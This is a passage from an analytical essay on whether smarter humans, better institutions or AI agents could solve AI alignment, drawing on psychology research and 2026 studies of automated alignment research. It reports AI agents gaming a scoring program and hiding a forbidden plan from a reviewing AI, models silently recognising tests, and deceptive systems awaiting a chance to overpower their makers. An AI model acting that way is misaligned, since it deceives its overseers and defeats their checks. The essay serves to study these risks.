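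Yudkowsky has slightly more hope for large prizes for good work already done, alongside speculative grants to promising people. A reader in 2022 suggested combining the two by offering $100 million for a solution and paying 100 leading mathematicians and machine learning researchers $1 million each to spend a year looking for one. Somebody would still have to choose the winner, but judging work several years later, when others have had time to look for flaws in it, should be easier than predicting who will produce it.

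Colbourn replies to item 40 that Yudkowsky may be right, but that people should find out by trying. The claim is about what would happen if somebody made the offers, and there is very little experience to go on. *What alignment-relevant abilities might Terence Tao lack?*, a question posted to a forum in April 2025, is more inclined to believe Yudkowsky and guesses that pay alone would not be enough. It considers Tao too old and asks whether someone could train two younger prodigies in whatever they lack.

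### Does exceptional ability carry over?

Psychologists have tracked what happens to people who show great ability early. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth began in 1971 as a planned 50-year project and has followed over 5,000 people in five groups, according to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*. For four of the groups, the researchers picked children with exceptional SAT scores at about age 12 or 13.

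Lubinski and Benbow use the study to argue that extra ability still makes a difference at very high levels, contrary to a popular belief. They divide more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1%, into quarters by their childhood scores. Over 25 years later, people in the highest quarter were more likely than those in the lowest to have a doctorate, a patent, an income in the top 5%, or a scientific or literary publication. When researchers ranked participants by mathematics scores alone, 33.2% of the highest quarter had doctorates, compared with 15.4% of the lowest and under 2% of the general population.

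The study also followed 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics or verbal reasoning as children. Of these, 44% earned a doctorate, 15% held a patent and 7.5% had tenure at a research university. In a similar group of 259 from a Duke University programme, the figures were 37%, 9% and 4.3%. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* reports that the differences within the top 1% also appear in random samples, so they probably don't result from who enters talent searches.

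This is good evidence for part of what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, that extra ability keeps helping well above the level of an ordinary scientist. A field with more able people should therefore do better, other things being equal. It also counts a little against item 40, because a single exam taken at age 13 predicted success decades later in a wide range of occupations. The high achievers included a holder of 43 patents, a lawyer who had argued more than ten cases before the US Supreme Court, and a professional poker player.

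But people earn patents, degrees and tenure by doing well against existing standards, and none of these achievements requires a new understanding of a problem that nobody knows how to state. Conceptual breakthroughs are too rare to count in a group of 320. Even if the exam measured general ability perfectly, a group that size chosen from the top 1 in 10,000 would contain only about one person five standard deviations above the mean. Most of the group did not earn a doctorate, so great ability isn't enough by itself for an academic career, though some of them presumably never wanted one.

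The kind of ability matters too. Among 563 participants who also took tests of spatial ability, mathematical and verbal scores explained 10.5% of the variation in the type of creative work they had produced by age 48, such as patents or humanities articles. Adding the spatial scores raised this to 18%. A search that started from mathematics prizes would find people with one kind of ability, and nobody knows which kind alignment needs.

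A few people can make an enormous difference. *Improving Gifted Talent Development* cites an estimate that the discoveries of roughly 100 scientists have saved more than 5.5 billion lives. The estimate probably overstates their contribution, since others might have made many of the same discoveries soon afterwards. Doctors could also improve these discoveries, which included penicillin and the measles vaccine, by trying them on patients.

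### Could anyone else have written the list?

Yudkowsky looks for people who can work out the difficulties of alignment unprompted, an ability that an exam wouldn't detect. In item 39 of *AGI Ruin* he writes that he did this himself with "the null string as input", a programmer's term for empty input. He finds it hard to expect real alignment work from people who waited for somebody else to persuade them. He doesn't know how to teach this ability, but thinks it is probably related to "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system could fail.

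Item 41 gives a test for this, which is whether someone could write his list from scratch. He says that reading the list and agreeing with it doesn't make anyone a core alignment researcher. He is sure that it contains mistakes, and thinks that finding and fixing them would take the same ability as writing it. Since nobody else had written such a list in the years he had worked on the problem, he concluded that humanity had only one person who could. He thought it possible but unlikely that others had known it all and been unable to write it up clearly.

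Evan Hubinger called this "a ridiculously unfair criticism" in a reply to the post. He argued that so many thoughts are relevant to alignment that no two people would list the same ones, and that several of Yudkowsky's items merely answer particular bad plans. He was confident that he, Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo or Scott Garrabrant had already published every core technical idea in the post. He matched nearly all of the 36 numbered items about the problem itself to earlier work or marked them as replies to bad plans.

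He then picked three items at random, 32, 34 and 15, to check more closely, but replaced 34 with 14 because 34 dealt with a particular plan. He matched item 14, on dangers that appear only when an AI could overpower its makers, with a paper he had co-written about a deceptive system that might watch for such a chance. For item 15, on rapid gains in ability, he quoted an essay by Ngo on how quickly AI might go from human level to superintelligence. For item 32, on training AI to imitate people, he quoted his own discussion of whether imitation could produce a powerful system.

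One commenter accepted the matches for items 14 and 15, with the reservation on item 15 that Ngo's passage covered speed but not Yudkowsky's further point that rapid gains might break several safeguards at once. The commenter rejected the match for item 32 because Hubinger's passage didn't cover Yudkowsky's argument that a system able to imitate human writing really well would have to think about as powerfully as a human, which would already make it dangerous. By that count Hubinger was right about two of the three items, though that is a small sample.

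Another commenter agreed that little in the list was new but thought Hubinger had missed the main complaint, which was that nobody else was discovering new items to add. In this commenter's view, Yudkowsky's earlier ideas had prompted even Hubinger's own paper. Yudkowsky invited Hubinger to name some difficulties missing from the list, and Hubinger gave five off the top of his head. One was that nobody could verify a model's safety without access to its training, however good their tools for looking inside it, because the model might have disguised its deception. Yudkowsky urged Hubinger to expand the five into a much longer list, though he considered the items in his own list more central.

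That exchange is the best evidence in the thread, and it supports Hubinger. He could find difficulties that weren't on the list, which is close to the ability item 41 describes, though he needed an invitation to write them down. The original test is now impossible to pass, since anyone who works on alignment has probably read the list or something based on it. Finding mistakes in the list would be a fairer test, but somebody would have to decide which corrections are right.

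Yudkowsky also had some prompting from others. When a reader doubted that the story of the null string matched his autobiographical writing, he changed it to a "nearly empty string of uncommon social inputs" and named several people who had told him that AI was important to look at, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the novelist Vernor Vinge.

A mathematics graduate student who was moving into alignment objected, more basically, that he couldn't think of any other field that demands this of its researchers. Nobody says that scientists must have independently discovered that climate change would be a problem before they can help with it. Von Neumann joined the atomic bomb project after other people had started it. Yudkowsky could reply that climate scientists can use thermometers to find out when they have missed something, whereas alignment researchers may have to notice a fatal problem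 before it produces any evidence. That is a good reason to want people who notice problems unprompted, but not to write off everyone who heard about alignment from somebody else, because whether a person hears of a problem before thinking of it depends largely on when they were born and whom they know.

The student also offered a simpler explanation of why nobody else had written the list: other researchers didn't think it would be especially helpful. He had drafted his own disagreements with the list but never published them. When Yudkowsky asked why not, the student said that a proper reply would have taken a lot of work, that he expected someone better known to write a better one, and that he feared for his reputation as a newcomer. Other readers told Yudkowsky that his scorn for people's ideas was keeping them quiet, although he suspected that they also feared other people's reactions.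 If people kept criticisms to themselves for these reasons, some may have kept new ideas to themselves too, which would make the silence Yudkowsky noticed weaker evidence that nobody else had anything to say.

### Would a von Neumann fall short?

Despite these doubts about recruits, a von Neumann who was young, interested and well read might still succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for people above his level because they want researchers who catch their own errors of judgement, which great scientists don't reliably do. Einstein, for example, spent much of his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that failed. One forum reader guessed that people like von Neumann and Tao were "significantly more sane than the average genius", but another replied that von Neumann had wanted to drop nuclear bombs on eastern Europe.

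This supports the view that brilliance doesn't guarantee good judgement, but it doesn't show that slightly more brilliant people would have it. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that such people might begin to have it.

They don't define a step. If it means one standard deviation, and von Neumann was at five, about eight living people are one step beyond him and probably nobody is two steps beyond. Somebody would have to produce people that able, whereas recruiters could start looking for von Neumann's equals tomorrow. At Colbourn's price, ten of them would cost $50 million a year, about seven times MIRI's budget. If one of them solved alignment, that would refute the claim that unenhanced people can't, but a year without results from all ten would prove very little, because Einstein took about eight years to work out general relativity.

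## Would greater intelligence cure overconfidence, or would training and better institutions?

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that making people smarter will produce researchers who no longer expect failing ideas to work. This assumes that overconfidence falls as intelligence rises. Psychologists have tested versions of that assumption on students, online volunteers and amateur forecasters. Intelligence helps people avoid some errors of judgement, but it seems to do little to stop them favouring their own ideas, which is probably the most dangerous error for somebody who believes they have solved alignment.

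### Favouring one's own side

Psychologists call this tendency myside bias. Stanovich, West and Toplak reviewed experiments on it in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013) and concluded that its size has very little to do with intelligence.

In one experiment, participants read that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. A second group read the same figure about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. The gap was just as large among the more intelligent half of the participants as among the rest.

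Stanovich and colleagues also describe a study of 15 beliefs that people's own circumstances tend to distort. Smokers, for instance, were less willing than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. When the researchers split a large group of students by ability, the more able half was no less biased on any of the 15. In earlier experiments, people listed arguments on a disputed question. More intelligent people thought of more arguments, but intelligence predicted much less well how many of those arguments went against the person's own position.

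More intelligent people are, however, better at setting their beliefs aside when experimenters tell them to. A typical test asks whether "cigarettes are good for the health" follows from the premises "everything people smoke is good for the health" and "people smoke cigarettes". It does, although the first premise is absurd. Stanovich and colleagues think that intelligence enables people to override a belief, but that they often don't do so unless something warns them to. If so, an organisation that kept asking its researchers for the flaws in their own ideas might get much better work from the cleverest of them.

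Most of this research used university students, who vary less in ability than the general population, and that narrower range makes correlations with ability look weaker. Stanovich and colleagues accept this, but point out that several of the correlations were zero.

### Seeing bias in other people

People also tend to think they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012), participants read descriptions of common biases and rated how prone they and an average person were to each. Those who did better on several measures of thinking had larger blind spots. The researchers also tested the participants for these biases, and the better thinkers were generally no less biased.

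One of the measures was a set of puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. For example, one asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard have answered 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

West, Meserve and Stanovich used self-reported university entrance scores. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, gave short ability tests to 1,057 Canadian and American adults in two experiments. In both, the correlation between ability and the size of the blind spot was 0.20, so ability accounted for about 4% of the variation. Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, had found no correlation with self-reported verbal scores and a small negative correlation with mathematics scores.

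Mandel and colleagues suspect that the blind spot partly results from how researchers ask about it. The questions tell participants that people in general show a bias, then ask about the average person. Participants can reasonably agree that the average person shows it without taking a view of themselves. In the first experiment, 74% of participants rated other people above the middle of the scale for bias, while 50% rated themselves above it. So the popular claim that clever people are especially blind to their own faults rests on a weak correlation that may not mean much.

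Their second experiment also tested six biases, and three of them shrank as ability rose. More able people were less swayed by irrelevant numbers in their estimates, and less inclined to judge a decision by its outcome or to accept a bad argument because they believed its conclusion. They were just as likely as anyone else to take credit for success and blame circumstances for failure. The result for irrelevant numbers was surprising because the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* lists that bias among several that are largely independent of intelligence. Researchers evidently haven't settled which biases ability reduces.

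The bias blind spot may still matter in practice. Scopelliti and colleagues found that people who thought they were less biased than their peers were less receptive to advice that would have corrected their judgement. If a research organisation made outside criticism optional, the people who most needed it would therefore probably decline it.

### What improved forecasts

Forecasting is closer to an alignment researcher's work than these tests are, because a forecaster must estimate how likely an event is and then find out whether it happens. From 2011 to 2013, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, ran a tournament in which five university teams competed to predict world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011. The winning team, from the University of Pennsylvania, recruited thousands of volunteers with university degrees and ran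 experiments on them.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 of these volunteers made about 199 events. Some people were consistently better than others. The best did well on tests of spotting patterns and resisting tempting wrong answers, so intelligence helped. Political knowledge, open-mindedness, spending longer on each question and revising forecasts more often also predicted accuracy. The volunteers were all well educated and, on average, more intelligent than the general population.

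These are correlations, but the team had also randomly assigned people to different kinds of help. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) gave some forecasters about 45 minutes of training at the start of the forecasting year. It taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence and other errors of judgement. Some forecasters worked alone, while others shared information and criticised each other's reasoning in online teams.

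The researchers scored each forecast by how far its probabilities were from what happened. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Someone who answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.5. The table shows average scores in the second year, by how long a question had been open.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
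| Alone, with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Elite teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, training and teamwork together cut the error score by 28%, from 0.39 to 0.28. That is a remarkable improvement for 45 minutes of training and a website, but it is less impressive than it sounds. On yes-or-no questions, someone who always gave the right answer a 56% chance would score 0.39, and a 63% chance would give a score of 0.28. Training also had a smaller effect than teamwork, and in the second year it made a statistically clear difference only in the middle weeks.

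The elite teams did far better. The researchers had grouped the 60 most accurate forecasters from the first year, whom they called superforecasters, into teams of twelve. Their scores didn't slip back towards the average in the second year, as we would expect if they had merely been lucky. Because these teams weren't randomly assigned, we can't tell how much of their advantage came from talent, effort or working with each other. But the researchers found the superforecasters by keeping score for a year, without needing to know what made them good.

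Mellers and colleagues report that all three methods improved two separate skills, calibration and resolution. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution is the ability to give high chances to events that happen and low chances to those that don't. Alignment researchers need both, but the researcher in the earlier example, who gave each of five plans a 20% chance, had only calibration.

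The forecasters' questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, after which everyone learned the answer. Alignment researchers often lack such feedback. In an earlier study by Philip Tetlock, professionals who estimated the chances of political events up to five years ahead often struggled to beat simple statistical rules or even chance. Experience doesn't necessarily help. Mellers and colleagues cite an experiment in which intelligence analysts were more easily swayed than college students by how a question described a risk, perhaps because the analysts had developed bad habits over years of work with little feedback. People who have spent a long time on alignment theory may be in a similar position. This supports Yudkowsky's doubts about experts, but it suggests that a lack of feedback is more to blame than a lack of intelligence.

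### People beyond the measured range

None of these studies covers people far above the present human range. If Mandel's 1,057 participants were a random sample of the population, there was about a 1 in 3,300 chance that any of them was at least five standard deviations above average in ability, the level used here as a stand-in for von Neumann. Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about people more able than that.

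A simple extrapolation from ordinary people is discouraging. Suppose the correlation between intelligence and good judgement is 0.2, an invented figure, and the relationship is the same at every level. The average researcher six standard deviations above the mean in intelligence would then be a better judge than about 73% of researchers three above it. That would be useful, but it is a small gain for an enormous enhancement. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be about 96%.

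Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect the effect of intelligence on overconfidence to be linear. They write in *If Anyone Builds It* that people a little beyond Einstein might begin to notice their own flaws and correct them "in dozens of different ways", so each improvement could presumably lead to others. Psychological research doesn't rule this out, but it doesn't support it either, because the most intelligent people studied don't seem to be approaching such a point. Intelligence might start to reduce myside bias at a level nobody has reached, or it might go on improving other abilities without reducing that bias.

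The method of enhancement matters too. In the online discussion of Yudkowsky's interview with The Trajectory, a commenter whose company works on gene editing described using large medical databases to find genetic variants associated with high scores on intelligence tests, then editing many of them into an embryo. The commenter thought existing data could already produce people with IQs in the high 100s or low 200s, though there is no reliable way yet to turn edited cells into embryos. Another commenter doubted that such large extrapolations made sense. People produced this way would be better at whatever the tests measure. If Stanovich and colleagues are right, that doesn't include resistance to myside bias, so these people could be brilliant theorists and still be as attached to their theories as anyone else.

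One answer is to enhance the other traits as well. The same commenter thought this would take more data, because genes seem to affect personality in more complicated ways than they affect intelligence. Another answer is that Yudkowsky never meant only IQ, since his long shots in 2023 included training people to rationalise less. But if better training is part of the remedy, how much could it do for people who haven't been enhanced?

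### Changing organisations and habits

A commenter on the interview who had studied cognitive biases as a neuroscientist agreed with Yudkowsky that people tend to believe what would benefit them and that humanity has a poor record with new projects on the first attempt. If overoptimism is the main fault, they wrote, "maybe just make some organizational and personal belief changes". They imagined a project whose central principle was to be extremely certain and get it right the first time. They thought this would help whether or not anyone enhanced human intelligence, and they doubted that enhancement would happen in time.

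The commenter was also a small example of the change they recommended. They had thought it would be very easy to get the most likely kind of early general AI to follow instructions. After more discussion of Yudkowsky's ideas, they worried that this belief came from their own biases, and described themselves as "thoroughly uncertain". Listening to a critic had made an ordinary person less confident, but it hadn't shown them who was right. Researchers could all become suitably uncertain and still not solve alignment.

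Yudkowsky complained in 2023 that present institutions can't tell real alignment work from bogus work, which is a reply to proposals of this kind. An organisation devoted to certainty would still have to decide when it was certain enough, and its reviewers might all miss the same flaw.

The complaint is too strong as a general claim about institutions. The same civilisation produced the forecasting tournament, through its government funding and university departments. The tournament began with 2,246 volunteers, most of them unknown, and paid $150 for the first year to each person who took part enough. It identified 60 people whose skill held up the following year. Before that, many scholars had doubted that such skill existed. An institution can evidently learn to tell ability from luck when the answers arrive soon enough to keep score.

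Part of alignment could work this way if researchers recorded predictions about each new generation of models and scored them. After a few years, funders would know whose judgement to trust on such questions and could give those people more say over what to fund. The field relies surprisingly heavily on reputation, given that it could keep this kind of record.

The record would stop being a reliable guide at the critical try, because a researcher who was right about five generations of weaker models might be wrong about the sixth. Yudkowsky's reply is strongest on this point. Even for questions with good feedback, the measured gains are modest. The earlier illustration required a fourfold cut in approvals of bad proposals for even odds. A 28% cut in forecasting error is not directly comparable with that, but it does not suggest that a short course would be enough.

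But 45 minutes of training is very little. Nobody has measured what would happen if a research field trained its members for years, paid critics to look for flaws in its leading proposals, and promoted people based on how accurate their predictions had been. Trying this would cost far less than enhancing human intelligence, and enhanced researchers would need the same institutions anyway.

### More time and money

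The commenter on the interview who wanted more time and money instead of enhancement expected alignment to be about as hard as machine learning, physics or philosophy. The commenter saw no reason why people should make rapid progress in machine learning but none in alignment.

Other readers argued that developers can easily test whether a system has become more capable but often can't tell whether a safety idea is an improvement, and that alignment is not especially profitable in the short run. One reader argued that theorists soon run out of useful things to do until more advanced AI provides new data. This reader added that if alignment were as hard as physics, people would be left with untested theories that were probably wrong. Many physicists, for example, expected the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, to find evidence for the theory of supersymmetry, but it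 has not.

Money mostly buys more researchers, so the dispute is partly about whether having more researchers can substitute for having brilliant ones. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the rate of progress with the number of researchers in several fields where progress is easy to count. For decades, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Each researcher contributed far less than before, and the industry made up for it by hiring more of them.

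This is encouraging for problems like chip design, where researchers knew what they wanted, could measure how close they were, and could divide the work among thousands of people. Some alignment work is like this, such as raising the share of planted flaws that auditors find or reducing how often a model lies about what it has done. The field also has room to grow. Eighteen times the estimated 300 technical safety researchers of 2023 would be 5,400, a small fraction of the people in machine learning. But Bloom and colleagues measured progress within approaches that somebody had already found, so their figures can't show how many ordinary researchers it takes to find a new one.

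Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) come closer to that question in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, which analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They counted a paper as disruptive if later papers cited it without also citing the earlier work it drew on, which suggests that it had provided a new starting point. Large teams tended to develop existing ideas, while small teams were more likely to disrupt them. As team size rose from one to fifty, papers' disruptiveness fell by about 70 percentile points. Most of the difference appeared when the same people moved between small and large teams, so it can't be explained only by more original people preferring to work alone.

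Citations are a crude measure of originality and don't measure whether an idea was true. The people who moved between teams may also have saved their boldest ideas for the small ones. Still, the pattern fits conceptual alignment work, where the field may need a different starting point more than a larger staff. It is a reason to avoid putting 5,000 people into one project, but not to avoid hiring them. The same money could support a thousand small groups with different assumptions, which would also make their mistakes more independent.

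A thousand groups would produce many bad ideas along with any good ones. In most of the fields that Wu, Wang and Evans studied, other people could tell the good from the bad over the following years by trying to use them. Alignment researchers can do this with ideas that make a difference to present models. But somebody would have to choose among ideas that matter only in a superintelligence before the critical try, and hiring more people to propose ideas would add more options without making the choice easier.

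## Could AI systems supply the missing ability?

Many AI developers hope to make up for the shortage of able people through automated alignment research, in which AI systems propose, run or check alignment research. In 2023 OpenAI planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power (Lermen 2026, *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*). Jan Leike similarly hopes to hand the hardest problems to AI.

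Yudkowsky and Soares think the plan to use AI to solve alignment is popular because researchers, too, privately doubt that they can solve it themselves. They write in If Anyone Builds It that AI is "the obvious thing to reach for" when you don't feel that you and your colleagues are up to a problem. That is unfair to people who want AI's help mainly because it is fast and cheap. But anyone who expects AI to find ideas that people never would is conceding much of the claim that today's researchers aren't able enough.

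### Useful help before danger

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano defended a modest version of the plan. He expected AI systems to start helping in small ways, such as generating ideas, noticing problems with them and suggesting changes, well before any system could double the pace of AI research. By the time one could, he thought AI would also be greatly speeding up alignment research. He pictured these early systems, rather than a single brilliant machine, practising on small tasks with quick feedback and then combining those skills in large projects alongside many people.

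He admitted that this doesn't remove the problem, since if humans can't solve alignment, it isn't obvious why AI systems would. AI would also speed up the research that makes AI dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that at today's pace alignment would take 30 years and an AI able to overpower humanity would take 10. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, the dangerous system arrives after one year and the solution after three. For the solution to arrive first, AI would have to speed up alignment research more than three times as much as capabilities research. Lermen expects AI to speed up capabilities research more, because gains in capability are easier to score.

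In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares raise two objections to relying on AI to solve alignment. First, they argue that an AI able to solve a deep problem that defeats the best human researchers would be smart enough to be dangerous, so developers would need to solve alignment before they could safely use it. Second, they argue that nobody could check whether its proposal was safe or would work, which also means developers have no right answers to train it on.

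The objection about danger assumes that alignment needs deeper thought than the best people can manage, which is close to assuming the ability claim. If progress has been slow because too few people have tried, thousands of copies of an AI no cleverer than a good researcher might be enough. Each copy would be much less dangerous than a superhuman genius, although thousands working together might not be. The objection about checking applies however clever the AI is, and researchers have begun to collect evidence about it.

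### Ten failures that researchers can score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents the kind of alignment research that is easiest to check. They chose ten known failures with public tests, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to answer harmful requests).

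Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a way to train the failure out of a small model, and wrote up the method before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five tests, and the agents shared their scores and code before trying again.

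The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If training raised a model's result on a test from 40% to 70%, the method had closed half the gap to a perfect result. The program combined the results from different tests with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when the results are uneven. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another would score 30%, instead of the 50% an ordinary average would give. If a method made no improvement on one of the tests, its score would be zero. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the test questions and didn't know about one further test that the researchers had held back.

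For all ten failures, the agents' top method improved the model's result on the hidden test. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They mostly held up in audits where another AI tried to provoke misbehaviour over several turns of conversation. The improvement didn't carry over when agents worked towards a single test instead of a variety of tests.

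Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. These researchers had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together supplied 30, covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150.

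The comparison was unfair to the people, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could see how a method scored and revise it, but the people could not improve the ideas they submitted. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. Researchers at the leading companies might also have done better with more time and stronger incentives.

On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while leaving the model's general abilities intact. Experienced people working on familiar problems with known tests still often failed when they had only one attempt. This slightly supports Yudkowsky's view that people rely heavily on retries. It doesn't show that the agents have better foresight, because they needed hours of trial and error.

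The agents performed similarly in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 that did not. For problems of this type, the agents apparently didn't need an experienced researcher to suggest a direction, but they did need people to decide what counted as a failure and to build reliable tests for it.

Most of their methods were also conventional. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own improved answers, which built on an established approach. When the researchers accepted only proposals that another AI judged novel, the winning methods did much better on power seeking in the audits but worse on sycophancy.

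Another AI caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of the agents it caught had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but a few had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed their code. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. The researchers note that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, so the low rate offers little reassurance about agents that might try harder.

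In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it raised that version's score in the alignment audit to 65%, using only about 2,400 examples. The model Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. Automated alignment research depends on each generation of AI helping to align a stronger one. But the difference in capability here was very small, the early version had already had some relevant training, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

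Anthropic's blog post about the study has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which leaves out the words "well-characterized". Those words matter because some failures are new, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to bother measuring, and so have no tests. The agents would have no target to work towards for these failures, which are the ones that worry Yudkowsky most.

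### Two questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set agents a harder kind of task. They gave an agent the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The researchers who wrote each paper then graded the agent's answer. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, which is close to alignment. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

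The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, rented chips and web access. They handled all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing machines that kept crashing. The study's authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's collaborators had estimated the chance of at least a weak acceptance, and their median answer was 30%.

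The authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. The problems began when early experiments gave disappointing results. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours, based on small, weak tests. With 110 hours left, it switched to arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

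The agents could also ask for reviews from other AI systems. The experiment's built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it found many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, without rethinking the research. This might mean that AI is already better at judging research than at doing it, which would support Christiano's view that checking is easier. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

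Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew an AI had written the work and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Some team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclose this as a possible bias. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one task with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw most of the same failures, though this model spent its whole budget in just over two days. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company limits that model's abilities in this kind of research. Newer models may well do better.

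Even so, the agents were weakest at the abilities the alignment field most needs. They could run an experiment but were poor at deciding whether it settled the question, or when to abandon an approach and start again. AI agents that did alignment research this way would run many competent experiments on the wrong problem. MIRI says roughly the same about human researchers.

### Does alignment have anything like a proof?

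AI has come much further in mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. Lermen explains that developers can train AI efficiently in subjects like mathematics and programming because a computer can score the answers and a model can't fake a good result. Most of alignment has no such score. Some of the properties developers want, such as not seeking power, are hard even to define.

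Some alignment work can be checked in the same way. If an AI found the formula that MIRI wanted for the shutdown problem, mathematicians could verify the proof. They would then have to decide whether a real network behaves enough like the ideal planner in the theorem, which no proof can establish.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks with a clear standard of success "crisp" and the rest "fuzzy". The hardest fuzzy tasks are those where human judgement is wrong in a consistent direction, rather than just uncertain. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think alignment research is full of these. For example, someone has to decide what good behaviour in a test implies about a system that could do serious harm. Lermen cites a finding that complicates such judgements. When Anthropic examined the internal activity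 of its Claude Mythos Preview model during tests, it found signs in 29% of transcripts that the model recognised it was being tested, but the model mentioned this in only about 1%.

Someone also has to combine many pieces of evidence into one judgement about whether a system is safe. Studies that agree count for much less if they share a doubtful assumption, as with the panels of experts in the earlier illustration. Working out how much their assumptions overlap is also a fuzzy task.

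Bowkis and colleagues argue that these problems could lead developers to release a misaligned system even if no AI tried to sabotage the research. Human researchers make errors too, but they expect AI's errors to be harder to catch. Training rewards an AI for work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones those judges miss. AI also makes mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. An agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Copies of the same AI are also likely to share the same blind spots.

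AI agents would also produce far more work than people could read. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents would produce about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. A thousand people reading full-time would read about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of that. Other AI systems would have to summarise the rest, and people would have to trust the summaries.

Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. The paper argues that other fields companies want to automate have similar problems with checking work, so a lot of money will go into solving them. It also compares much of alignment research to biology, physics and computer science, where people have a decent record of judging each other's work. But Carlsmith warns that mistakes in those fields may do less harm than mistakes in alignment, and that the solutions might arrive too late if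 AI improves very quickly.

Testing an AI's proposals would not remove the need for human judgement either. *Automation collapse* argues that if people rely on experiments to validate an alignment method, they will have to do much the same safety work whether a person or an AI wrote the method. On this view, AI can supply ideas, which may be very valuable, but people must still decide which ones to trust. Yudkowsky and Soares think people are not good enough at deciding this.

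### Barriers that intelligence does not remove

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, questions whether ability is the main constraint on alignment research. It criticizes what it calls the "big" version of automated alignment, which assumes that AI capability limits alignment research, so the research will speed up as AI becomes more capable and more dangerous. Some researchers and forecasters have concluded from this assumption that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

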